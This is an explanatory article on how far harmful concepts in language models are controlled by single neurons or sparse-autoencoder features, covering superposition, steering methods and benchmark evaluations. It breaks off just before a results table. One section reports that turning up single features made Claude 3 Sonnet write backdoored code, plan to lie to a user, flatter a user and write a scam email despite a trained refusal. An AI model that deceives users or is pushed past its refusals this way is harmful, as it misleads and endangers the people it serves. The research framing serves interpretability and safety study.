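# How far harmful concepts in language models can be controlled through single neurons or features

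## What it means for a concept to be localised in one unit

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. Some of this research asks whether a concept is localised in a single unit of the model. For example, a single unit might represent suicide, a malicious character, or knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so that turning the unit up brings the concept into the text and turning it down removes it.

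Localisation matters for safety. If harmful concepts were localised in single units, a developer could monitor those units or switch them off, and anyone else with access to the model's internals could switch them on. But "localised" can mean several things, and an experiment that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and a stack of layers reads from this vector and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

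$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention block's output and $m^{(i)}$ the feed-forward block's.

The feed-forward block first multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, which gives a longer list of numbers. It then passes each number on its own through a non-linear function $\sigma$, which typically flattens negative values to zero or nearly so. A second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. Leaving out a normalising step, this is

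$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A neuron is one coordinate $h_j$ of the hidden list $h$. Its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs make it active. The block adds $h_j w_j$ to the stream, where $w_j$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$, so the neuron always pushes the stream along the same line, with a strength set by $h_j$. Many recent models use a gated variant in which a second projection multiplies each hidden coordinate, but $W_{\text{out}}$ works the same way. The models examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) have from about 12,000 to about 524,000 neurons each.

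Every neuron gives a direction, but a direction can be any vector of the right length, and almost all of them mix several neurons, such as a little of neuron 1, a good deal of neuron 2 and a negative amount of neuron 3. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reason for looking at neurons in particular. In a space such as the residual stream, one could in principle rotate all the axes, undo the rotation in the matrices that read the stream, and have a model that behaves identically, so a single coordinate there has no special standing. The function $\sigma$ breaks this symmetry because it acts on each hidden coordinate separately. The neurons therefore form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they do.

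### Superposition

A single neuron is often active for more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that is active for a single concept is monosemantic. Most neurons seem to be polysemantic. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

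The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five made-up concepts in two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important concepts when the concepts were often present together, but more than two when each was rarely present.

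Five concepts can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart around a circle. If only concept 1 is present, the readout along its own direction is 1, the readout along each neighbouring direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two are negative. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero leaves only concept 1 active. If concepts 1 and 3 are present together, however, their sum points along direction 2. After the same subtraction, the readout for concept 2, which is absent, is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31, while the readouts for concepts 1 and 3 are both zero. This kind of error is called interference. Interference is tolerable as long as such coincidences are rare, and they usually are because most concepts are absent from most texts.

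Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern in real models. Some neurons distinguished the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from its two words appearing separately, but on a wider body of text they were also active on many unrelated phrases. The summed activity of three such neurons separated "social security" nearly perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, though none of the three did so alone.

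Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one concept, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two concepts. Preventing superposition therefore would not guarantee one neuron per concept.

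### Features as a proposed remedy

If concepts are overlapping directions, a natural move is to search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, either the hidden list of a feed-forward block or the residual stream, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. In Bricken and colleagues' version the encoder computes how active each item is,

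$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each item $i$ is a feature, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training penalises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a multiple of the sum of the activities $f_i$. The second penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Without it, the SAE could rebuild $x$ in many ways, most of which a reader could not interpret.

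Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096 features. A co-author scored features and neurons, without knowing which was which, for how well an explanation fitted their activity across its whole range. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a hypothesis. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. One feature was active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron matched this feature. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron with the most similar activity was active on a mixture of non-English languages.

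That is a good case for features as cleaner units, but two results in the same work qualify it. First, the rebuilt vector is only an approximation, and replacing the block's activations with the SAE's output lost 21% of the block's contribution to prediction. Second, the number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, there was one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. A claim that a concept occupies "one feature" is therefore always relative to a particular SAE.

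### Three ways to change a unit

A unit being active when a concept is present shows only a correlation. To learn what the unit does, researchers change its activity while the model runs. Suppose the residual stream at some token is $x = (2, 1)$, and a feature has direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and current activity $z = 1$.

One option is to add a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha d.$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the result is $(2,1) + (3,4) = (5,5)$. The same vector is added at every token, regardless of how active the feature was there.

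Clamping instead fixes the unit's activity at a chosen value $c$. For a neuron that just means overwriting $h_j$ with $c$. For a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, spell out the procedure, which follows Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet: encode $x$, keep the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, overwrite the one activity, decode, and put $e$ back. Because the decoder is linear, all of this reduces to

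$$x' = x + (c - z)\, d.$$

Clamping to 6 here gives $(2,1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5,5)$, as before. At a token where the feature was already at 4, clamping to 6 would add only 2 units of $d$, while the first method would still add 5.

Ablation removes the unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0:

$$x' = x - z\, d = (1.4,\ 0.2).$$

Mean ablation sets $z$ to its average $\bar{z}$ over some body of text, so that $x' = x + (\bar{z} - z)\,d$. If the average is 0.4, the result is $(1.64, 0.52)$. The choice between zero and the mean can matter because, as Arora and colleagues note, zero is simpler but may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

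Strong steering has the same problem, but worse. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that getting a visible effect generally requires pushing a feature to a level it would not usually reach, which often breaks the model. A unit pushed to ten times its natural maximum may not do what it does in ordinary text.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

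A unit is sufficient for a concept if activating it is enough to make the concept appear. It is necessary if removing it makes the concept disappear or weaken. It is specific if changing it affects the concept and little else, and changing other units does not have the same effect.

A steering experiment that only turns a unit up can show that the unit is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary or specific. A fire alarm in an office block illustrates the difference. Setting it off empties the building, so it is sufficient to make people leave. It is not necessary, because people still go home at half past five when it is disconnected, and a power cut or a smell of gas would also empty the building. Nor is it specific, because it also stops the lifts and summons the fire brigade. Someone who had only ever set off the alarm might still conclude that leaving the office is "located"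 in it.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They use "sufficient" in a different sense from the one above: a group of neurons is sufficient if keeping it preserves the prediction when the other neurons in its layers are removed. They measure damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. To test the six neurons, they switched off the rest of the neurons in the six layers, except four that matter on many prompts of every kind. The divergence was 4.56 with all six neurons removed, 0.68 with only the strongest kept, and 0.06 with all six kept. The strongest neuron alone therefore preserved most of the prediction,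 but the other five could compensate for its loss, since removing it and keeping them left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07.

If ablating a unit changes nothing, the unit may therefore be irrelevant, or it may be one of several that can each perform the same function. Such redundancy is not universal. In another of Shilov and colleagues' groups, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

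An ablation that does damage needs a control too, since taking out almost anything makes a network somewhat worse. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity with the control built in:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc(random set removed)} - \text{acc(chosen set removed)}}{\text{acc(intact)}},$$

where acc is accuracy on the task and the random set matches the chosen one in size and type. If an intact model scores 80%, falls to 76% without a random set and to 40% without the chosen one, necessity is 36/80, or 0.45.

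Specificity is measured by comparing how much performance on a task drops when its own set of parts is removed with how much it drops when the sets for other tasks are removed. When the parts were whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads, one of the two selection methods gave a difference of 0.7 percentage points, so those parts were mostly necessary but hardly specific. Sets of individual neurons were far more specific, but a neuron that matters for one sentence about a subject may not matter for the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example.

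### How many neurons carry a concept

Gurnee and colleagues measured how localised a concept is by limiting how many neurons a probe could use. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some property is present in the text. They lowered the limit from 256 neurons to 1 and recorded how the probe's accuracy changed. A concept looks local if one neuron does as well as 256, and spread out if accuracy falls sharply. They tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

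Broad contexts, such as a text's being in French or in a particular programming language, often had what looked like a dedicated neuron in the middle layers, while phrases like "social security" relied on combinations of neurons. Setting a French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its loss on French text by 8% and hardly affected its loss in other contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 0.2%, so the larger model barely depends on its French neuron even though that neuron also identifies French.

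Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing has limits. It provides little evidence about causes, and a probe restricted to as few neurons as possible will miss redundant ones. A concept that needs three neurons also may not be in superposition. For example, "living female footballer" could be the conjunction of a neuron for living people, one for women and one for football.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, later trained probes on SAE features across 113 datasets. These probes gave no consistent gain over ordinary probes on the raw activations, and using more features worked better than using few. If features were the model's real concepts, a handful should have made excellent probes. Researchers still use probes on one or five units to compare learned dictionaries, for instance in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

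Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons undervalued neurons because they examined the feed-forward block's output, whose coordinates are not privileged, instead of its hidden neurons. Switching to the hidden neurons reduced the number of units needed to account for subject-verb agreement about a hundredfold. With a better method of choosing neurons, around 200 were enough in Llama 3.1 8B, which is as compact as an explanation using SAE features. This weakens the claim that compact explanations require units other than neurons. But it doesn't support the idea of one neuron per concept, since agreement still took around 200 neurons and is a narrow, constantly used skill.

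In Shilov and colleagues' survey of ten million test prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. The survey's closest equivalent to a harmful concept is a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. Groups that promote a topic's vocabulary made up 9.0% of the groups they classified and covered only 3.0% of the prompts that any classified group explained. The method can miss groups, so these figures are not upper limits.

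### Harmful topics, dispositions and knowledge

"Harmful concept" covers at least three things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

A harmful topic is a subject that a text can be about, such as suicide. To show that a unit controls a harmful topic, an experimenter must use prompts that don't invite the topic and find that it appears more often when the unit is active than when it isn't, and more often than when a random unit is activated by a comparable amount. The resulting text may be harmless, since a paragraph about suicide could be a helpline's advice.

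A harmful disposition is a tendency to behave harmfully, which is different from writing about harmful topics. A model shows this disposition when it gives a worried parent advice that would injure the child, however the advice is worded, but not when it simply writes a story about a poisoner. Testing for the disposition requires measuring how often the model behaves harmfully across many answers to questions in unrelated areas. If a test checked only for harmful topics, a unit could pass it by making the model write about villains, without changing how the model treats people.

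Harmful knowledge is information that would help someone do damage. Testing whether a model has it requires questions with known answers, because alarming output may be wrong, and a comparison with guessing, which gets 25% on four-option questions. Showing that an intervention removes the knowledge also requires checking that related harmless knowledge survives and that the harmful knowledge does not return when the question is reworded. The same difficulty arises in work on "knowledge neurons", which links single neurons to harmless facts about people and places.

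In most experiments, another language model, called an LLM judge, grades the output against a written rubric. In the scheme that Jørgensen and Hansen use, GPT-4o gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for coherence (whether the text is fluent), relevance (whether it follows the instruction) and concept presence (whether it works in the target concept). The scores need to be separate because strong steering can raise one while ruining the others. For example, a reply that just repeats "baseball" forty times contains the target concept but is neither fluent nor relevant to the instruction.

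The rubric also determines which claim is tested. A judge that looks only for mentions of a subject can measure a topic but not a disposition, however many outputs it grades. Even a well-aimed rubric may measure less than it seems to. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a language model judged whether the tokens on which two SAE units were both active captured what the units had in common. It answered yes for 38% of the pairs whose overlap did well on a held-out test, and for 37% of the rest. Grading a paragraph for fluency is surely easier than judging units, but nobody could have told from the judge's answers alone that they carried almost no information.

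## Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and their side effects

Bricken and colleagues found their features in a model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people use. Eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it did. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, then turned single features up or down and looked at what the model wrote.

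### Finding and labelling the features

The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, so training took less compute. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Many features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

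The researchers could not read through all 12 million features, so they searched with prompts. They gave the model a sentence about a topic, listed the features most active on a particular token, and read each feature's label, which a Claude model had written from examples of text that activated it. The most active features were often for punctuation or syntax. In that case, the researchers used several prompts on the topic, kept the features active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. They also looked at features whose directions were close to that of a known feature, and at features with a large estimated effect on the next word.

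Templeton and colleagues checked the labels of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, by having Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations of each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label fits exactly). The text nearly always matched the label where a feature was strongly active, but less reliably where it was weakly active. The bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They use "specificity" to mean only that the concept is present when the feature is active. Anthropic's next study examined specificity in the sense defined above.

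Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity.

### Clamping and the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues used the clamping procedure given earlier, $x' = x + (c - z)\,d$, at every token in both the user's prompt and the model's reply. They measured $c$ in multiples of the highest activity they had seen for that feature in the SAE's training data. If the highest activity is 4, clamping the feature to ten times its maximum means $c = 40$. A feature for a bridge would normally be at zero in a conversation about pancakes, so this clamp would add $40d$ to the stream at every token.

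In most of their experiments, the researchers clamped features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The researchers suspect they needed values outside the natural range because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. If they are right, the need for such large values suggests that a single feature normally carries only part of a concept.

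Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was clamped to ten times its maximum. Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a 24-hour demonstration in which anyone could talk to a version of Sonnet with this feature turned up. Simon Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked this version for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it said was fitting because of the bridge's striking orange colour. The reply was fluent and answered the question, but it brought in an unrelated bridge. The demonstration is good evidence that turning up the feature is enough to make Sonnet bring up the bridge, but not that Sonnet needs the feature to do so.

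Turning a feature for errors in computer code either up or down changed the model's output. The feature was active on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, the model produced an error message for an error that did not exist. When they turned it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault. A negative clamp does more than remove the feature's contribution, though, as ablation would, because it pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction.

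Templeton and colleagues carried out true ablations in a few harmless cases, setting active features to zero one at a time. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the answer "Sacramento" depended most on features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was 0.12. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it suggests that a list of the most active features may miss some of those behind a harmful answer.

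### Safety-relevant features

The part of the paper most relevant to safety is a set of features whose labels concern deception, bias, dangerous code and crime. Templeton and colleagues raised the activations of several of these features and compared the results with the model's default output.

| What the feature is active on | What changed when the researchers turned it up |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | The model wrote a short program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided |
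| Backdoors in code | The model wrote a backdoor into a program |
| Hatred and slurs | The model alternated between racist text and condemnation of itself for writing it |
| Flattery | The model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented a well-known saying |
| Secrecy | The model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | The model wrote a fraudulent request for money that it refused to write by default |
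| Inner conflict | The model admitted that it could not "forget" a word, after claiming by default that it had |

These results cover harmful topics and something closer to harmful dispositions. The scam email result matters most for misuse, since clamping one feature was enough to get past a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model. By contrast, the inner-conflict feature made the model more honest, as did turning up a feature for openness.

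Each row, however, rests on a chosen example. The paper doesn't report the share of prompts on which clamping a feature worked, or compare the effect with that of a random feature clamped equally strongly. The table therefore shows only that clamping one feature can be enough to produce the behavior on some prompt. A plan to lie in one scratchpad doesn't measure the model's tendency to lie, which is why the later work on persona features in GPT-4o scored many answers. For biological weapons, the paper describes a feature but shows no steered output.

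Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and they state that their work does not show that any of these features are useful for safety. They also point out that the hateful output came from forcing the model to do what it was trained to resist, so it does not show how the model behaves in normal use.

A feature's label can be misleading about what switching the feature off would do. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, the feature estimated to contribute most to the word "cannot" in Sonnet's refusal was one that is active on texts about drugs, theft, violence and abuse. A developer who switched off this "harm" feature to make the model safer might have weakened its refusals instead.

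The researchers also tested whether they needed an SAE. In seven cases where feature steering had worked, they built an alternative direction by subtracting the model's activations on one or two contrasting examples from its activations on one or two examples of the concept. Steering with this direction worked about as well as feature steering in two cases and failed in five. The comparison favours features, but the alternative directions were built from very few examples. The benchmark AxBench later compared the methods much more thoroughly.

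### One concept, many features

The paper contains a good deal of evidence against the idea that each concept has its own feature. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each covering something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had seen features for base64 split in the same way. The Golden Gate Bridge also involves more features than the demonstration suggests. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the largest dictionary were the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks in general.

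Harmful topics are also spread across several features. The paper's appendix lists six features from the largest dictionary with labels that mention biological weapons, and others for modified viruses and smallpox. Turning up one of the six might well be enough to bring the topic into a text. But a developer who turned one down to remove the topic would leave at least five others in place, and the list includes only features the researchers happened to find.

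Other concepts had no feature. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often its name appeared in text. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features for the same chance.

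The model can know about a concept even when the dictionary has no feature for it. In the paper's example, it can specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". This is a serious problem for anyone relying on features as a list of harmful knowledge to watch or delete, since the most specialised information is also likely to be rare in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet. They estimate that extracting the rest with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

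### What else changes when a feature is turned up

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) used benchmark scores instead of single examples. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from the largest Sonnet dictionary, and steered each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model's answers follow stereotypes in nine categories, such as age and gender. They also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

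Sonnet's abilities held up reasonably well at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. If the strengths are in the same units as before, the Golden Gate experiment, at ten times the maximum, was well outside this range, and Sonnet would have done worse on an exam even though a user chatting with it might not have noticed.

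Within the safe range, many features changed the model's answers in the way their labels suggested. Raising the strength of a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, while the same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 points. A feature for political neutrality moved that share from 32% to 50%, an even split.

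Other effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it doesn't appear to be active on texts about immigration. A feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. Someone choosing between the two features by label to control the model's answers on immigration would therefore have picked the one with the smaller effect.

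A feature that is active on discussions of gender bias in professions gave the study's most awkward result. In the May paper, turning it up made Sonnet prefer "she" for a nurse and then comment on the history of gender stereotypes. In October, moving it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. More "awareness" of gender bias thus did not reduce it, and the feature affected age bias, which its label does not mention, at least as much. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender, which BBQ then counts as bias. It also notes that a feature's label describes the subject of the texts on which the feature is active, not the direction in which it will push an answer.

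Turning up either of two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias within the safe range. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

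In terms of the three claims set out earlier, these features were often sufficient to change an answer but frequently not specific, even at strengths that left general ability intact. The cause of the off-target effects is less clear. When the researchers reworded the prompt to shift the abortion and immigration answers in a small side experiment, they saw off-target effects comparable to those of steering. This suggests that some of the spillover comes from associations between political positions that the model learned from text, which a cleaner dictionary would not remove. Some may also come from the method. For instance, the researchers steered the user's question along with the reply, which could change how the model processes the question. They also drew only ten answers per question, so small differences are unreliable.

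*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported the same trade-off in a different model, where steering to improve safety behaviour degraded unrelated abilities.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing millions of features on every benchmark is slow. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examines whether quick measurements can predict which features will cause bad side effects when steered. It covers 300 features in each of four open models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

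For each feature $f$, Duan added its direction at the last token of a varied set of text passages and recorded two things. The first was stability, which is whether the push changes the model's predictions in the same way each time. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens in passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$\text{stability}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|.$$

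A feature that always raises and lowers the same words in the same proportions scores 1. The second measure, collateral spread, was the average number of features in a later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in the predictions. Without that division, a feature could seem to have few side effects only because it did very little.

Duan then tried to predict both from measurements that need no steering. These included how closely other features' directions crowd the feature's own, how often the feature is active and alongside which others, and how strongly its direction affects which tokens the model outputs. In all four models, the predictions ranked features better than a baseline using only how often each feature is active. The average gain in rank correlation was 0.39 in GPT-2-small, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama.

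A more practical test was to rank unseen features by predicted cleanliness and steer the best and worst of them on new text. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0), although the difference in spread was not significant under the strictest statistical correction. In Pythia, the clean group was clearly better only on stability. The clean group in Llama had less spread (0.21 against 0.28), but stability was about 0.2 in both groups, so even the features predicted to be cleanest changed the model's predictions in quite different ways from one passage to the next. In Gemma, the only improvement was a small reduction in spread.

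No single measurement worked best everywhere. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2-small, for example, while the effect on the vocabulary was the best predictor of spread in Llama. A developer would have to steer a few hundred features to refit the method for each model and dictionary. The measure of spread also counts how features change inside the model, not how the generated text changes, so it would not by itself have revealed that a gender feature affects age bias.

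### Features that survive retraining

All of this assumes that features are stable across SAE training runs. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points (called seeds) can learn largely different features. A feature that controls a harmful concept may therefore depend on the SAE's training run as much as on the language model.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, which shrinks weights that the SAE hardly uses. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and its decoder closely matched those of a feature in another run. The penalty raised the proportion of live features that were shared from less than 2% to about 35%.

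The penalty also improved steering. The researchers drew 300 live features at random from each kind of SAE, had a language model write a label for each, and steered each labelled feature on three prompts. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, found that the text had moved towards the label in 57 of 900 cases (6.3%) without the penalty and in 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

Both gains are smaller than they look. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE used for steering, so 35% of those is roughly 600 features, compared with at most about 330 before. The penalised SAE has only 555 cases because 115 of the 300 features drawn from it did not receive a valid label. Counting those features as failures would lower its success rate to 72 in 900, or 8%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test a small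 one without the penalty. If they are right, there is a trade-off between stability and coverage, because Templeton and colleagues needed larger dictionaries to find rarer concepts.

When Jedryszek and Crook steered randomly chosen features in Pythia-70M, the text moved towards the feature's label about one time in sixteen. This low baseline may be the more important number. It suggests that features like the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers picked because they worked, are a poor guide to how a typical feature behaves. The figure itself doesn't apply to Sonnet, because Pythia-70M is a tiny model and the study used one fixed strength for every feature.

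By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

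## How steered text is scored, and how features compare with other methods

In Jedryszek and Crook's test, which gave a success rate of 6.3%, the judge decided only whether the text had moved towards the feature's label. A reply can do that and still be gibberish or ignore what the user asked. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often simply asking the model would have worked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by grading each steered reply on three scales and putting SAE features through the same test as prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector. A steering vector is any direction that researchers add to a model's activations to steer it.

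### Three grades for each reply

The concepts in AxBench are feature labels that Wu and colleagues took from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with explanations written by language models. The features come from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The researchers drew 500 labels for each of four tasks, which cover two layers each of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. Most labels are mundane, such as rental services, user interface layout, or biographical information.

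For each concept they drew ten everyday instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection. The steered model had to follow the instruction and work the concept into its reply. GPT-4o-mini then scored the reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three separate rubrics, which covered the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues had found that a judge with a single rubric usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction.

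The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For concept $c$, relevance $r$ and fluency $f$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

and the score is 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 2 give 2. Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A single 2 with two 1s gives 1.2, and three 1s give 1. An ordinary average would award 1.33 to a fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), whereas the harmonic mean gives it 0.

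Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same scheme, published some examples of graded replies. A model with its "China" feature turned up was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. The reply scored 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0. A model with its "alcohol" feature turned up was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned the user about excessive drinking. That reply scored 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance, which gave it 1.5 overall.

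The lowest score above 0 is 1, so if a method averages 0.165, at most 16.5% of its replies managed all three things at once.

### Choosing the strength

Every steering method needs a strength setting, and the best setting varies from concept to concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept. They picked the strength with the highest overall score on five of the ten instructions and reported its score on the other five.

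Without this split, luck would inflate the results. Suppose a feature has no effect, but its concept is common enough that one reply in ten scores 1 anyway, while the rest score 0. The true average is 0.1 at every strength. But with five independent replies at each of 14 strengths, the best-scoring strength will average about 0.36. On five new instructions, that strength would be expected to average 0.1. A cumulative count can be inflated in the same way, because it counts a prompt as a success for a unit if any of the strengths tried brings out the concept.

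Because the split leaves only five instructions for choosing a strength, the researchers will sometimes have picked one that scored well by luck and missed a better one. The reported scores are therefore somewhat below what each method could achieve at its best strength.

### How features did against other methods

The table shows the average overall scores, from 0 to 2.

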